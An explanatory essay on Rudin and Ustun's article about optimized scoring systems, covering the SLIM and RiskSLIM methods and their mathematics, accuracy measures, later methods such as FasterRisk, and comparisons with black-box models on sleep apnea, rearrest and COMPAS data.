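# Rudin and Ustun's "Optimized Scoring Systems: Toward Trust in Machine Learning for Healthcare and Criminal Justice"

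## The article's argument and the prize competition behind it

*Optimized Scoring Systems*, by Cynthia Rudin, then at Duke, and Berk Ustun, then at Harvard, is an article about whether hospitals and courts need black-box prediction models, which nobody can read. It appeared in September 2018 in *Interfaces*, a journal of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research (roughly, the use of mathematics to make practical decisions). Rudin and Ustun claim that new methods can build transparent models that are often as accurate as black-box ones, and that these methods have already had an impact in medicine and criminal justice. They conclude that the overall need for black-box models in those fields is in question.

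### Scoring systems

The article's transparent models are scoring systems, which add up a few small whole-number points and convert the total into a prediction. Rudin and Ustun illustrate them with CHADS2, which they call arguably the most widely used predictive model in medicine. It estimates the one-year risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

| Item | Points |
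|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack | 2 |

| Total | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old with hypertension and diabetes has three points, which means a risk of 5.9%. If she has also had a stroke, she has five points and a risk of 12.5%. She and her doctor can both work this out without a calculator, and if her chart wrongly lists diabetes, she can work out exactly how much difference the mistake makes.

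In a risk score such as CHADS2, each total corresponds to an estimated probability. The other kind of scoring system is a decision rule, which gives a yes or no answer depending on whether the total passes a threshold.

Rudin and Ustun trace scoring systems back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of success and failure on parole in Illinois. Intensive care units use the APACHE and SAPS scores to estimate the risk of death, and emergency doctors use TIMI and HEART for chest pain and heart attacks. Scores in criminal justice include the Ohio Risk Assessment System and the Salient Factor Score. Rudin and Ustun report that nobody had optimized any of these for predictive performance on data. Experts set the points for some scores by judgment alone. For others, statisticians fitted a regression model and then rounded its coefficients to whole numbers, which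 can lose part of what the model had learned. If Rudin and Ustun are right, the scores in use may well predict less accurately than scoring systems can, so poor performance by one of them is weak evidence against scoring systems in general.

### Black boxes and measures of accuracy

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. In the lecture slides *Scoring Systems*, Rudin defines it as a model that obeys domain-specific constraints that help people understand it. People cannot follow the workings of a black-box model, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

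A model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret, and disclosure solves only the second problem. A neural network stays opaque even if its developer publishes every number in it, whereas a secret formula could turn out to be a simple sum. The court cases that motivate the article are about secrecy, while its experiments mostly compare scoring systems with methods that are complex but public. The link between them is the assumption that if a short table can match the best complex methods anyone can run on the same data, a vendor's secret formula is unlikely to be much more accurate. That seems reasonable, but it remains an inference unless someone tests the vendor's product.

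Accuracy has several measures, which an invented example can define. Ten patients get a score, and five turn out to have the disease.

| Total points | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the doctor treats any total above 1 as a yes, she flags four of the five sick patients, a true positive rate of 80%, and one of the five healthy ones, a false positive rate of 20%. If she also counts a total of 1 as a yes, she catches the fifth sick patient, but her false positive rate rises to 60%. When screening for a disease, people often accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

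AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting a tie as half. The table contains 25 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in 20 and ties in 4, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rudin and Ustun would consider 0.8 excellent for most of the problems in their article.

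Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Two of the three patients with two points are sick, so a risk score with 67% beside "2" would be well calibrated at that point, but one with 30% would not. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every percentage on the card would leave the AUC at 0.88, but a doctor who relied on the percentages would underestimate everybody's risk. The article's measure of calibration error, CAL, is a distance between predicted and observed risks across all patients, where 0% is best.

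### The argument

Rudin and Ustun do not set their argument out as numbered premises, but it comes to this:

1. People must be able to challenge predictions that bear on their health or liberty.
2. Companies that sell predictions profit from keeping their models secret, so the market will not supply open ones by itself.
3. Equally accurate interpretable models often exist.
4. Optimization can find them.
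5. Models found this way already work in practice.
6. So the need for black boxes in medicine and criminal justice is in doubt.

The argument requires only a slight preference for readable models, which is enough to decide between two models that are equally accurate and cost the same. Because it assumes so little about the value of openness, it gives no guidance when the black box is better. Rudin and Ustun do not say how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a model it can read.

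Rudin and Ustun argue that people need to be able to challenge predictions, and most of the cases they cite come from criminal justice. One, according to them, is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. He had little means of challenging the score or finding out how the company's formula produced it. This case fits their argument best. With a public points table, Rodriguez could have recalculated his score and shown the parole board how the error had changed it, though the table would not have prevented someone from entering a wrong answer.

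*People v. Chubbs* fits the argument less well. Rudin and Ustun describe it as a California appeals court ruling that companies need not reveal how their software works, and they connect it with Billy Ray Johnson, who was imprisoned on evidence from a program named TrueAllele. But TrueAllele interprets DNA samples, and nobody is proposing to do that with a five-item scoring system. The case is therefore a reason to want disclosure, but it gives little reason to think scoring systems could replace the software.

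According to the article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* let judges use scores such as COMPAS but limited their role as evidence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2017. Rudin and Ustun contrast this American trend with the European Union's "right to explanation", which they expected would let people obtain explanations of algorithmic decisions about them.

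That right is better established in 2026. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU announced a ruling that the EU's data protection law obliges companies to explain the procedure they actually applied in terms the person can understand. The Court ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough and that national law may not make trade secrets a blanket exception. It also suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which a points table makes easy to see. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex delays the classification rules and requirements for the high-risk systems concerned until December 2, 2027 at the earliest, so the right's practical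 reach before then is unclear.

Rudin and Ustun do not expect regulation alone to be enough, because of the incentives in their second premise. A company that hides its model never has to justify a particular prediction or answer for a mistake. Transparency would help buyers at sellers' expense, so sellers have had little reason to find out whether a simple model would do as well. The reasoning is plausible, though the article offers no data on prices or profits to support it. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the history above, since Rudin and Ustun say that the vast majority of predictive models in healthcare and justice are scoring systems, which means secrecy is clearly not universal.

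### Why expect an accurate simple model?

The case for expecting an accurate interpretable model rests on what the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 called the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For many prediction problems, many quite different models predict almost equally well. For example, a prisoner's age, number of past arrests and time since the first arrest carry much of the same information, so a model can give more weight to one and less to another with little loss of accuracy. Support vector machines, random forests and neural networks are all among these good models, and Rudin and Ustun see no inherent reason why interpretable models should not be among them too.

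The Rashomon effect makes an accurate interpretable model possible, but having "no inherent reason to exclude" such a model does not prove that one exists in a given case. A problem might have a thousand near-best models, all with two hundred terms. Rudin and Ustun acknowledge that a model with all the characteristics users want may not exist for a particular problem. Models with the same overall accuracy can also disagree about individuals, so replacing a black box with an equally accurate table could change who gets parole without changing the error rate.

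Someone therefore has to search for an accurate, interpretable model for each problem, and the search is difficult. Requiring few terms and whole-number points turns model-building into a hard optimization problem, and it is much easier to find an accurate model that nobody can understand. Rudin and Ustun are thus unimpressed when a vendor tries an older interpretable method, gets poor accuracy and concludes that the job needs a black box, because the older method may have missed a good model. Their own methods, SLIM for decision rules and RiskSLIM for risk scores, search for the best model of a given form and give a proven limit on how far the result falls short of it on the training data.

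### Practice and prizes

The article relies mainly on three projects to support its premise that such models already work in practice: screening for sleep apnea, the seizure score 2HELPS2B, and predicting rearrest from the records of released prisoners. These projects are not equally practical, since the rearrest project was a study of past records. Elsewhere, the authors' manuscript uses attention as a measure of impact. For instance, it notes that a paper on their screening questionnaire for adult ADHD had 11,574 views by September 22, 2017. Views show that people were interested, but not that clinicians used the questionnaire or that patients benefited from it.

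The work was a finalist for the 2017 Daniel H. Wagner Prize, an INFORMS award for operations research in practice, and *Interfaces* published it in the special issue on that competition. According to the issue's *Introduction*, there were six finalist papers. The winning team, from Lehigh University and the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections, built an optimization model that assigns inmates to institutions and schedules their programs.

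Cynthia Rudin and Berk Ustun have won awards outright for related work. INFORMS lists both as winners of the 2019 Innovative Applications in Analytics Award, for models that predict seizures in intensive care. Rudin also won the 2016 award, for work on the clock-drawing test for cognitive impairment, and Ustun won the 2017 student paper award of the INFORMS Computing Society.

INFORMS, in *Daniel H. Wagner Prize for Excellence in the Practice of Advanced Analytics*, describes the Wagner Prize as an award for strong mathematics, good writing and verifiable success in practice. It adds that the prize "does not explicitly consider impact", unlike its Edelman Award, whose judges weigh impact heavily, and that a small but very successful application could easily win. A place among the finalists is therefore decent evidence that specialists thought well of the mathematics and writing, and saw some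 real success in use. It is hardly evidence of how much patients or defendants benefit, and the judges did not rule on whether courts and hospitals can do without black-box models.

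## How the scoring systems are computed and what is proved about them

SLIM and RiskSLIM assign a whole number of points to each candidate item, such as age over 60 or a prior arrest. Most items get zero points and are left out of the scoring system. Both methods search for the scoring system that best fits past records among all those a user would accept.

### The two problems

Suppose there are N people in the records. For person i, the label y is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not, and each item x is usually 1 or 0. Write λ for the points, with an extra constant λ₀ that sets the threshold. The total is then

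$$s_i = \lambda_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j x_{i,j}$$

SLIM's decision rule predicts "yes" when this total is above zero. It solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i] + C_0\,\|\lambda\|_0$$

The first term is the share of people the rule misclassifies. The second adds a penalty C₀, set by the user, for each item with nonzero points. If C₀ is 0.01, an item must lower the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The points must come from a small set of whole numbers, such as −10 to 10, and have no common factor, because a card with 10, 10 and 20 points makes the same decisions as one with 1, 1 and 2 if the threshold is also divided by 10. Users who consider missed cases worse than false alarms can give them more weight.

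RiskSLIM keeps the price per item and the whole-number points, but replaces the count of errors with the logistic loss, the quantity that ordinary logistic regression minimizes:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0\,\|\lambda\|_0, \qquad \text{risk}_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}$$

The logistic loss is larger when a wrong prediction was more confident. If the card gives someone a risk of 88.1%, the loss is 0.13 if the event happens and 2.13 if it does not. A model whose predicted risks are too extreme incurs large losses on the cases it gets wrong, so models with a low logistic loss tend to be well calibrated.

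The article's two cards for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years show the difference.

| Item | SLIM | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 24 at release | 2 | 1 |
| Age 40 or over at release | −1 | −1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 | |
| Two or more prior arrests | | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 | 1 |
| Prior arrest for a misdemeanor | 1 | |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | | 1 |

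A 22-year-old with six prior arrests, one for a misdemeanor and none under a local ordinance, scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points on the SLIM card. This is above the threshold of 1, so the card predicts an arrest. The same person scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points on the RiskSLIM card. Adding the card's constant of −1 gives 2, so the predicted risk is 1/(1+e⁻²), or 88.1%.

With yes-or-no items, that formula can only produce risks from a short fixed list: 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and so on. The seizure score 2HELPS2B has the same percentages on its card, although it predicts something different. Each RiskSLIM point multiplies the odds of the event by e, about 2.7. A point in CHADS2, the stroke score, multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, so RiskSLIM in this form could not have given any item an effect that small.

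### Why the search is hard, and how RiskSLIM does it

With 20 candidate items, a constant, and whole-number points from −10 to 10, there are 21²¹ (about 6 × 10²⁷) possible scoring systems, too many to check one by one.

SLIM's optimization problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that commercial software can work on. Each person gets a yes-or-no variable that marks whether the scoring system misclassifies them, and everything else is linear. The program grows with every person in the data, which makes large datasets difficult.

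RiskSLIM's loss is curved, and the natural tool for a curved, bowl-shaped function is a cutting-plane method. It works like this:

1. Take one card and calculate the loss there, along with its slope. These define a flat plane that touches the bowl at that point and lies on or below it everywhere else. The plane is a "cut".
2. Using the highest of the cuts so far as a stand-in for the loss, find the card with the lowest stand-in loss plus item prices.
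3. Calculate the true loss of that card, add a cut there, and go back to step 2.

The minimum in step 2 is a lower bound on the true value of any card, and the lowest true value found so far is an upper bound on the optimal value. The search ends when the two bounds are equal. Only the calculation of cuts uses the data, so the computation on the data grows linearly with the number of people.

Step 2 is a hard integer program because points must be whole numbers and each item used adds a fixed penalty. Without these two conditions, it would be easy. The solver has to finish the program every time, because the value of an unfinished solution might not be a valid lower bound. Each new cut makes the next program harder, until the solver cannot finish one in a reasonable time and the method stalls.

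Rudin and Ustun's lattice cutting-plane algorithm, developed for RiskSLIM, replaces this series of integer programs with a single branching search. It starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement and solving an easy linear program over the full range of points. If the solution gives an item 1.5 points, the algorithm splits the range into one part where the item has at most 1 point and another where it has at least 2, and works on each part separately. When a solution comes out in whole numbers, the algorithm adds a cut there. It discards any part whose lower bound is no better than the value of the best scoring system found so far. The lowest bound among the remaining parts is always a valid lower bound for the whole problem, so the algorithm can add the next cut without first finishing an integer program.

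Rudin and Ustun compared the two methods on a simulated dataset with 20 features and 50,000 cases. The ordinary method stalled after 86 cuts, and its best card after six hours was poor. The lattice algorithm found a near-optimal card in 9 minutes and the optimal one in 234. "Near-optimal" means within 10% of the best possible value, according to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), their fuller account of RiskSLIM, which was later revised. The algorithm spent the rest of the six hours narrowing the gap between that card's value and the proven limit on how good any card could be, because finding the best card does not prove that it is the best.

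The simulated problems were deliberately difficult, and on those with fewer than 15 features the ordinary method did about as well. The main obstacle is therefore the number of features. Extra cases add little computing time by comparison. The article's rearrest risk score took 20 minutes to fit on 22,530 cases.

### What an optimality gap proves

If the search stops early, it still gives a card with some value V and a lower bound on the value of every permitted card. The optimality gap is the difference between the two as a share of V. A gap of zero means that no permitted card is better. In the fuller account's experiments on the prisoner data, RiskSLIM had 20 minutes to find a card with at most five items and points from −5 to 5. It reached a loss of 0.609 with a gap of 3.9%, so no card of that kind can have a loss below about 0.585 on those records.

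When a rounded regression predicts badly, there may still be a better card that meets the same requirements. But if a card with an optimality gap of zero predicts badly on the training data, the requirements are the cause, and the user can try relaxing them.

The proof covers only cards made from the candidate items that the user supplied. If the user offered age cutoffs of 24 and 40, it does not cover a card with a cutoff of 30 or a short decision tree. Even when the gap is zero, an interpretable model of another form could be more accurate. The proof also applies only to the training data, so it does not show how well the card would perform on patients at another hospital. RiskSLIM's gap is measured in logistic loss, which does not convert directly into AUC. A large gap is also hard to interpret. On a dataset of spam emails, RiskSLIM's gap after 20 minutes was 27.8%, which may mean that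 a much better card exists or only that the solver had not yet ruled one out.

### From the training data to new cases

Rudin and Ustun also give three generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a decision rule can do on new cases than on the training data. The simplest says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every card in the permitted set L satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|L| - \log\delta}{2N}}$$

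where |L| is the number of permitted cards. The more cards a method can choose from, the more easily one of them fits the training data by luck, and more cases make such luck less likely.

The following numerical example is an illustration and does not come from Rudin and Ustun's paper. With 20 features and a constant, there are 21 numbers to choose. If each is a whole number from −10 to 10, it has 21 possible values, so |L| is 21²¹. For 22,530 cases and 95% confidence, the square root in the bound is about 3.9 percentage points. A card that misclassifies 35% of the training cases would then very probably misclassify no more than 38.9% of new ones. Allowing at most five items lowers the 3.9 points to 2.6. Without that limit, but with only 1,922 cases, the size of the sleep apnea dataset, the margin is 13.2 points, which is too loose to be much use.

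The other two bounds count fewer scoring systems. One uses the penalty per item, C₀. A scoring system with no items has an error of at most 100%, so the best system's total penalty for items can't exceed 1, and it has at most 1/C₀ items. A penalty of 0.01 allows 100 items, so the bound excludes nothing when only 20 are available. The other bound uses number theory to leave out scoring systems whose points share a common factor, but in the illustration above this removes only about one in 800,000.

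In their appendix, Rudin and Ustun reasonably say that bounds like these are not generally tight enough for practical use, but that their form matters because it suggests that a simple model that fits well should keep working. In the main text they make a stronger claim, that learning theory guarantees similar performance in training and testing. For a dataset of a couple of thousand patients, cross-validation, which tests each model on cases held out of its training, is much better evidence than the bounds. The bounds also concern error rates, so they do not cover calibration, and they assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

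### Does direct optimization beat rounding?

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows how rounding regression coefficients can go wrong. Coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half the items. Rescaling first so that the largest coefficient is 5, then rounding, gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. This keeps every item, but the totals are about 3.4 times too large for the formula that converts them to risks, so a person whose risk should be 73% gets 97%.

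Rudin and Ustun tested both kinds of rounding on the seizure data. The mean calibration error (CAL) on held-out recordings was 2.5% for RiskSLIM, 3.7% for simple rounding and 11.5% for rescaled rounding. Under some of the rounded scores, patients with more points had a lower observed risk, which the doctors found unacceptable. A different version of this test in the fuller account gave 2.5%, 7.0% and 12.4%. That account also defines CAL as an average absolute difference, while the article uses a Euclidean distance, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.

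A careful statistician would probably lose less than the 11.5%, because one can keep the rescaled points and estimate new percentages for each total. Ustun and Rudin tried a standard correction of this kind on other datasets. It improved calibration but could not restore information lost in rounding or correct the order of misranked totals.

Rudin and Ustun also built stronger methods to compare with RiskSLIM. One fits 1,100 regressions, rounds their coefficients to make scorecards, adjusts each card's point values one at a time until the loss stops falling, and picks the best card. The table compares this method with rescaled rounding and RiskSLIM on six public datasets, with at most five items per card. Each cell gives CAL and then AUC on held-out data.

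| Dataset | Rescaled rounding | Pooled, rounded and adjusted | RiskSLIM | RiskSLIM's optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 19.5%, 0.813 | 3.1%, 0.854 | 2.6%, 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer | 16.2%, 0.846 | 7.1%, 0.841 | 5.0%, 0.843 | 0.0% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 8.0%, 0.951 | 4.6%, 0.986 | 1.8%, 0.989 | 0.0% |
| Rearrest | 24.2%, 0.692 | 1.4%, 0.676 | 2.4%, 0.699 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 29.5%, 0.875 | 16.3%, 0.913 | 11.7%, 0.928 | 27.8% |
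| Telemarketing | 11.2%, 0.700 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 3.5% |

RiskSLIM performs best overall, but the pooled method comes close on most datasets and is better calibrated on the rearrest dataset. Most of the improvement over traditional rounding seems to come from accounting for the loss when choosing whole-number coefficients, which does not require a proof of optimality.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, make a stronger case for rounding. They select a few features by stepwise regression, fit a penalized logistic regression to those, then rescale and round the coefficients. They compared this method with SLIM on 22 public datasets, allowing five features and points from −3 to 3, and gave SLIM up to six hours per model. Both methods averaged 86% accuracy. The results were also nearly identical on the seven datasets where SLIM found a provably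 optimal card, which suggests that the time limit doesn't explain why SLIM did no better.

Jung and colleagues also offer an explanation. Suppose a full model's scores follow bell curves of equal width among the positives and the negatives, and treat simplification as random noise. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

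where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With γ at 0.25, an AUC of 0.90 falls only to about 0.87. Ranking people correctly is a forgiving task.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jung and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC but not calibration, and their method is a form of rescaled rounding, which mainly worsens calibration in the table above. Their result is good evidence that exact optimization adds little for a plain yes-or-no rule with no special requirements. A doctor who needs to know whether a patient's risk is 12% or 50% has more reason to want exact optimization, or at least a method that takes the loss into account.

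### Requirements that users set

Direct optimization has a clearer advantage when users impose operational constraints. The doctors on the sleep apnea project wanted a false positive rate below 20%, about five items at most, and points with medically sensible signs (hypertension, for instance, must not lower the predicted risk). SLIM includes these requirements in the optimization problem. With standard methods, Rudin and Ustun had to train models under many settings and check which ones complied. Of 975,000 models from elastic net, a common form of penalized regression, 1.0% met all the requirements. Of 39,000 models from lasso, a closely related method, 4.8% did. Ridge regression, support vector machines and decision trees produced no models that met them all.

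The 1.0% figure overstates the problem, since it still leaves nearly 10,000 models to choose from and depends on which settings one tries. It matters more that the best lasso and elastic net models needed eight items to match the sensitivity of SLIM's five-item card. SLIM enforces the limit on the false positive rate only on the training data, and the article's card had a rate of 20.9% on held-out patients, slightly over the doctors' limit.

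After the first version of the seizure score, the doctors asked for a card with at most four items and gave a list of rules about which EEG measurements could appear together. RiskSLIM solved this problem to optimality within 20 minutes and reached an AUC of 0.801. Traditional rounding could not satisfy all the rules. The pooled methods could, but each required fitting 33,000 models, and none reached an AUC above 0.745. Someone who had tried only those methods could easily have concluded that no four-item card could reach an AUC of 0.8. The requirements did lower the AUC, since a regression with 29 variables and no limits on its form reached 0.844.

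### Faster methods since 2018

RiskSLIM is still slow with many features, and its code relies on a commercial solver. FasterRisk, which Rudin helped to develop, is faster but does not prove that its models are optimal. It builds a model one item at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, and then collects other models that use different items and fit almost as well. For each model, it tries a range of multipliers on the coefficients before rounding them, and it divides the total score by the same multiplier when calculating the risk. This avoids the exaggerated risks that rescaled rounding produces, and it means the card's risks are not limited to RiskSLIM's fixed list of percentages.

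The whole process takes minutes on a laptop and returns many cards. Liu and colleagues show two cards for breast lesions, with different items and test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859, so a doctor could choose between them on medical grounds. They prove an upper bound on the loss that rounding can add. They don't have a similar proof that the earlier steps find the best items, because the search assumes that a good model with five items contains a good model with four.

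Exact methods have also advanced. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), a review, reports that researchers have solved sparse logistic regression, which resembles RiskSLIM's problem but allows fractional coefficients, with hundreds of features, though the technology is still less mature than for ordinary least-squares regression. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) adapts SLIM's formulation to search all scoring systems that perform within a set margin of the best, and can find the one that most favors a given group. Researchers can therefore study how fair a scoring system can be at a given level of accuracy without listing every model.

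Work in 2026 has mostly changed the objective being optimized. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) starts from RiskSLIM but maximizes a close lower bound on AUC. It predicted better than the baseline methods on three of four real datasets, though it used only a small sample of each to save time. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) optimizes the value of the decisions a score leads to, weighing correct alarms against false ones. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) instead builds scorecards by gradient boosting, which adds small corrections one at a time and can capture nonlinear effects. Across its classification datasets, these scorecards predicted competitively while using 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, a popular regression-based tool.

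## Accuracy against black-box models on past records

A proof of optimality compares a scoring system only with others of the same form. To find out whether the scoring system predicts as well as a black-box model, researchers train both on past records and test them on records they held back. Rudin and Ustun report that without limits on a model's form or size, most methods reach similar AUCs in most applications. Their three main projects roughly fit this pattern, with some important exceptions.

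### Sleep apnea

In obstructive sleep apnea, the throat repeatedly closes during sleep and interrupts breathing. Diagnosis requires an expensive night in a sleep laboratory, so doctors need a way to decide whom to send. In *Clinical prediction models for sleep apnea*, Ustun, Westover and colleagues (2016) analyzed 1,922 adults who had taken the overnight test at Massachusetts General Hospital, 77% of whom had the condition. The researchers wanted to know whether facts a hospital normally has on file, such as age, weight and diagnoses, would predict the condition as well as the symptoms that screening questionnaires usually cover, such as snoring and sleepiness.

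Rudin and Ustun compared SLIM with seven other methods by cross-validation. The table lists AUCs for SLIM, with at most ten items per card, and for ridge regression, which did slightly better.

| Information used | SLIM | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history only | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| Symptoms only | 0.670 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.785 | 0.804 |

Medical history is clearly more informative than symptoms, whichever method one uses. Symptoms are still useful, however. In *Efficient Screening in Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Sequential Machine Learning Models*, snoring was among the five most useful items for telling apnea from insomnia, along with age, sex, weight and hypertension. The Boston patients supplied their medical history on a form, so the Boston study did not test automatic screening from hospital records. Kanno, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) have since pursued the same idea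 in *Development and Validation of Prediction Models for Severe Obstructive Sleep Apnea*. Because many patients notice no symptoms, they built a model from eight facts available in routine Japanese health examinations.

The 2018 article reports that, on medical history, SLIM had an AUC of 0.770 and a support vector machine had 0.759. Rudin and Ustun conclude that SLIM is not clearly less accurate than the best black box. But the support vector machine was the only really complex method they tried on these patients. They did not try random forests, boosted trees or neural networks. Ridge regression did slightly better than SLIM, but it is only a weighted sum with many decimal weights, so its lead reflects the accuracy lost by keeping the card short and simple and is not evidence about black boxes.

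SLIM's AUC also needs some care. A SLIM card gives only one point on the curve behind the AUC. To draw a whole curve, the researchers trained 19 separate cards, each with a different cap on false positives, and joined the points. They drew the other methods' curves in a similar way, so the comparison is fair, but a clinic would use one card and get one point. The article's card is this one:

| Item | Points |
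|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The card predicts apnea when the total is above 1. According to the article, it detects 61.4% of cases at a false positive rate of 20.9% (the clinical paper has 61.6% and 20.8%). A man needs only one of the listed risk factors. A woman needs two of these three: age 60 or over, hypertension, and a body mass index of at least 40. Ustun and colleagues get this slightly wrong. They write that a woman must have a body mass index of at least 40 plus one of the other two, but a woman over 60 with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 at any weight. The mistake shows that people can misread even a five-line model, though the points table made it possible to catch the error with mental arithmetic.

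The established alternative is STOP-BANG, an eight-item score that includes snoring and tiredness. It detects 83.6% of cases, but its false positive rate is 43.6%, more than double the 20% limit that the Boston doctors had set. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is almost the same for both tests, at 40.5 points for SLIM and 40.0 for STOP-BANG. A positive result is stronger evidence from SLIM, where it multiplies the odds of apnea by 2.9, against 1.9 for STOP-BANG, but a negative result is stronger evidence from STOP-BANG, where it cuts the odds to less than a third, while SLIM's halves them. Among patients like those in Boston, about 62% of people with a negative SLIM result would have apnea, so SLIM cannot rule out the condition in that group.

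The two pairs of figures also come from different patients. STOP-BANG's come from people awaiting surgery. Ustun and colleagues cite two later studies of people referred for suspected sleep problems, in which STOP-BANG's false positive rates were 52% and 86%. A proper comparison would test both scores on the same people.

### Rearrest

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used US Department of Justice records on 33,796 prisoners whom 15 states released in 1994. They tried to predict six kinds of arrest within three years, using 48 yes-or-no items about age, sex, criminal history, time served and substance abuse, but not race. They trained each method on two thirds of the prisoners and tested it on the rest. SLIM could use at most eight items.

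The table shows test AUCs for most of the methods. Random forests and boosting combine many decision trees, while CART, a method from 1984, grows a single tree.

| Arrest for | Share of prisoners | SLIM | Ridge regression | Support vector machine | Boosting | Random forest | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offense | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
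| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SLIM is within 0.02 of the best method on five of the six problems, which is impressive for a card with at most eight items. On the sixth, fatal violence, it trails boosting by 0.08, so Rudin and Ustun are too generous to SLIM when they say that all the methods except the older decision trees perform similarly on all six problems. Fatal violence is presumably what a parole board would most like to foresee. But the test set contained only about 80 such cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

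The statement also overstates how well random forests did, though the test may have underrated them. Zeng and colleagues built every curve from the yes-or-no predictions of 19 models, each with a different penalty for missed cases. A method that predicts no for nearly everyone gets an AUC of 0.50. But a random forest also gives the share of its trees that vote yes, which can rank people usefully even if it never reaches half. Ranking prisoners by this share might well give a higher AUC.

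None of these models is very accurate. The article's RiskSLIM card for any arrest has an AUC of about 0.70. Its SLIM card has a true positive rate of 76.6% and a false positive rate of 44.5%. Of 100 typical prisoners, 59 would have a new arrest. The SLIM card would flag 45 of them, along with 18 of the 41 who would not. The black-box models do about as badly, perhaps because the records omit so much. Zeng and colleagues had almost no data on education, employment or family, and valid entries on drug treatment for less than 14% of prisoners. Complex methods might be more accurate with richer records. They might also gain from exact numbers in place of yes-or-no items. This change made little difference in most cases, but it improved the support vector machine by 7.7% on fatal violence.

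### COMPAS

The 1994 records contain no COMPAS scores, so comparing accuracy with COMPAS requires other data. The news organization ProPublica matched the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues analyzed these data with CORELS, a method that finds the best short list of if-then rules. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the resulting list. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses, and it predicts no arrest for anyone else. Rudin reports that its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

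Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found much the same in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of the Broward defendants, and a regression using only age and number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8%. They also showed short descriptions of 1,000 defendants to people recruited online. The majority answer of 20 people was correct for 67.0% of these defendants, and COMPAS was correct for 65.2%.

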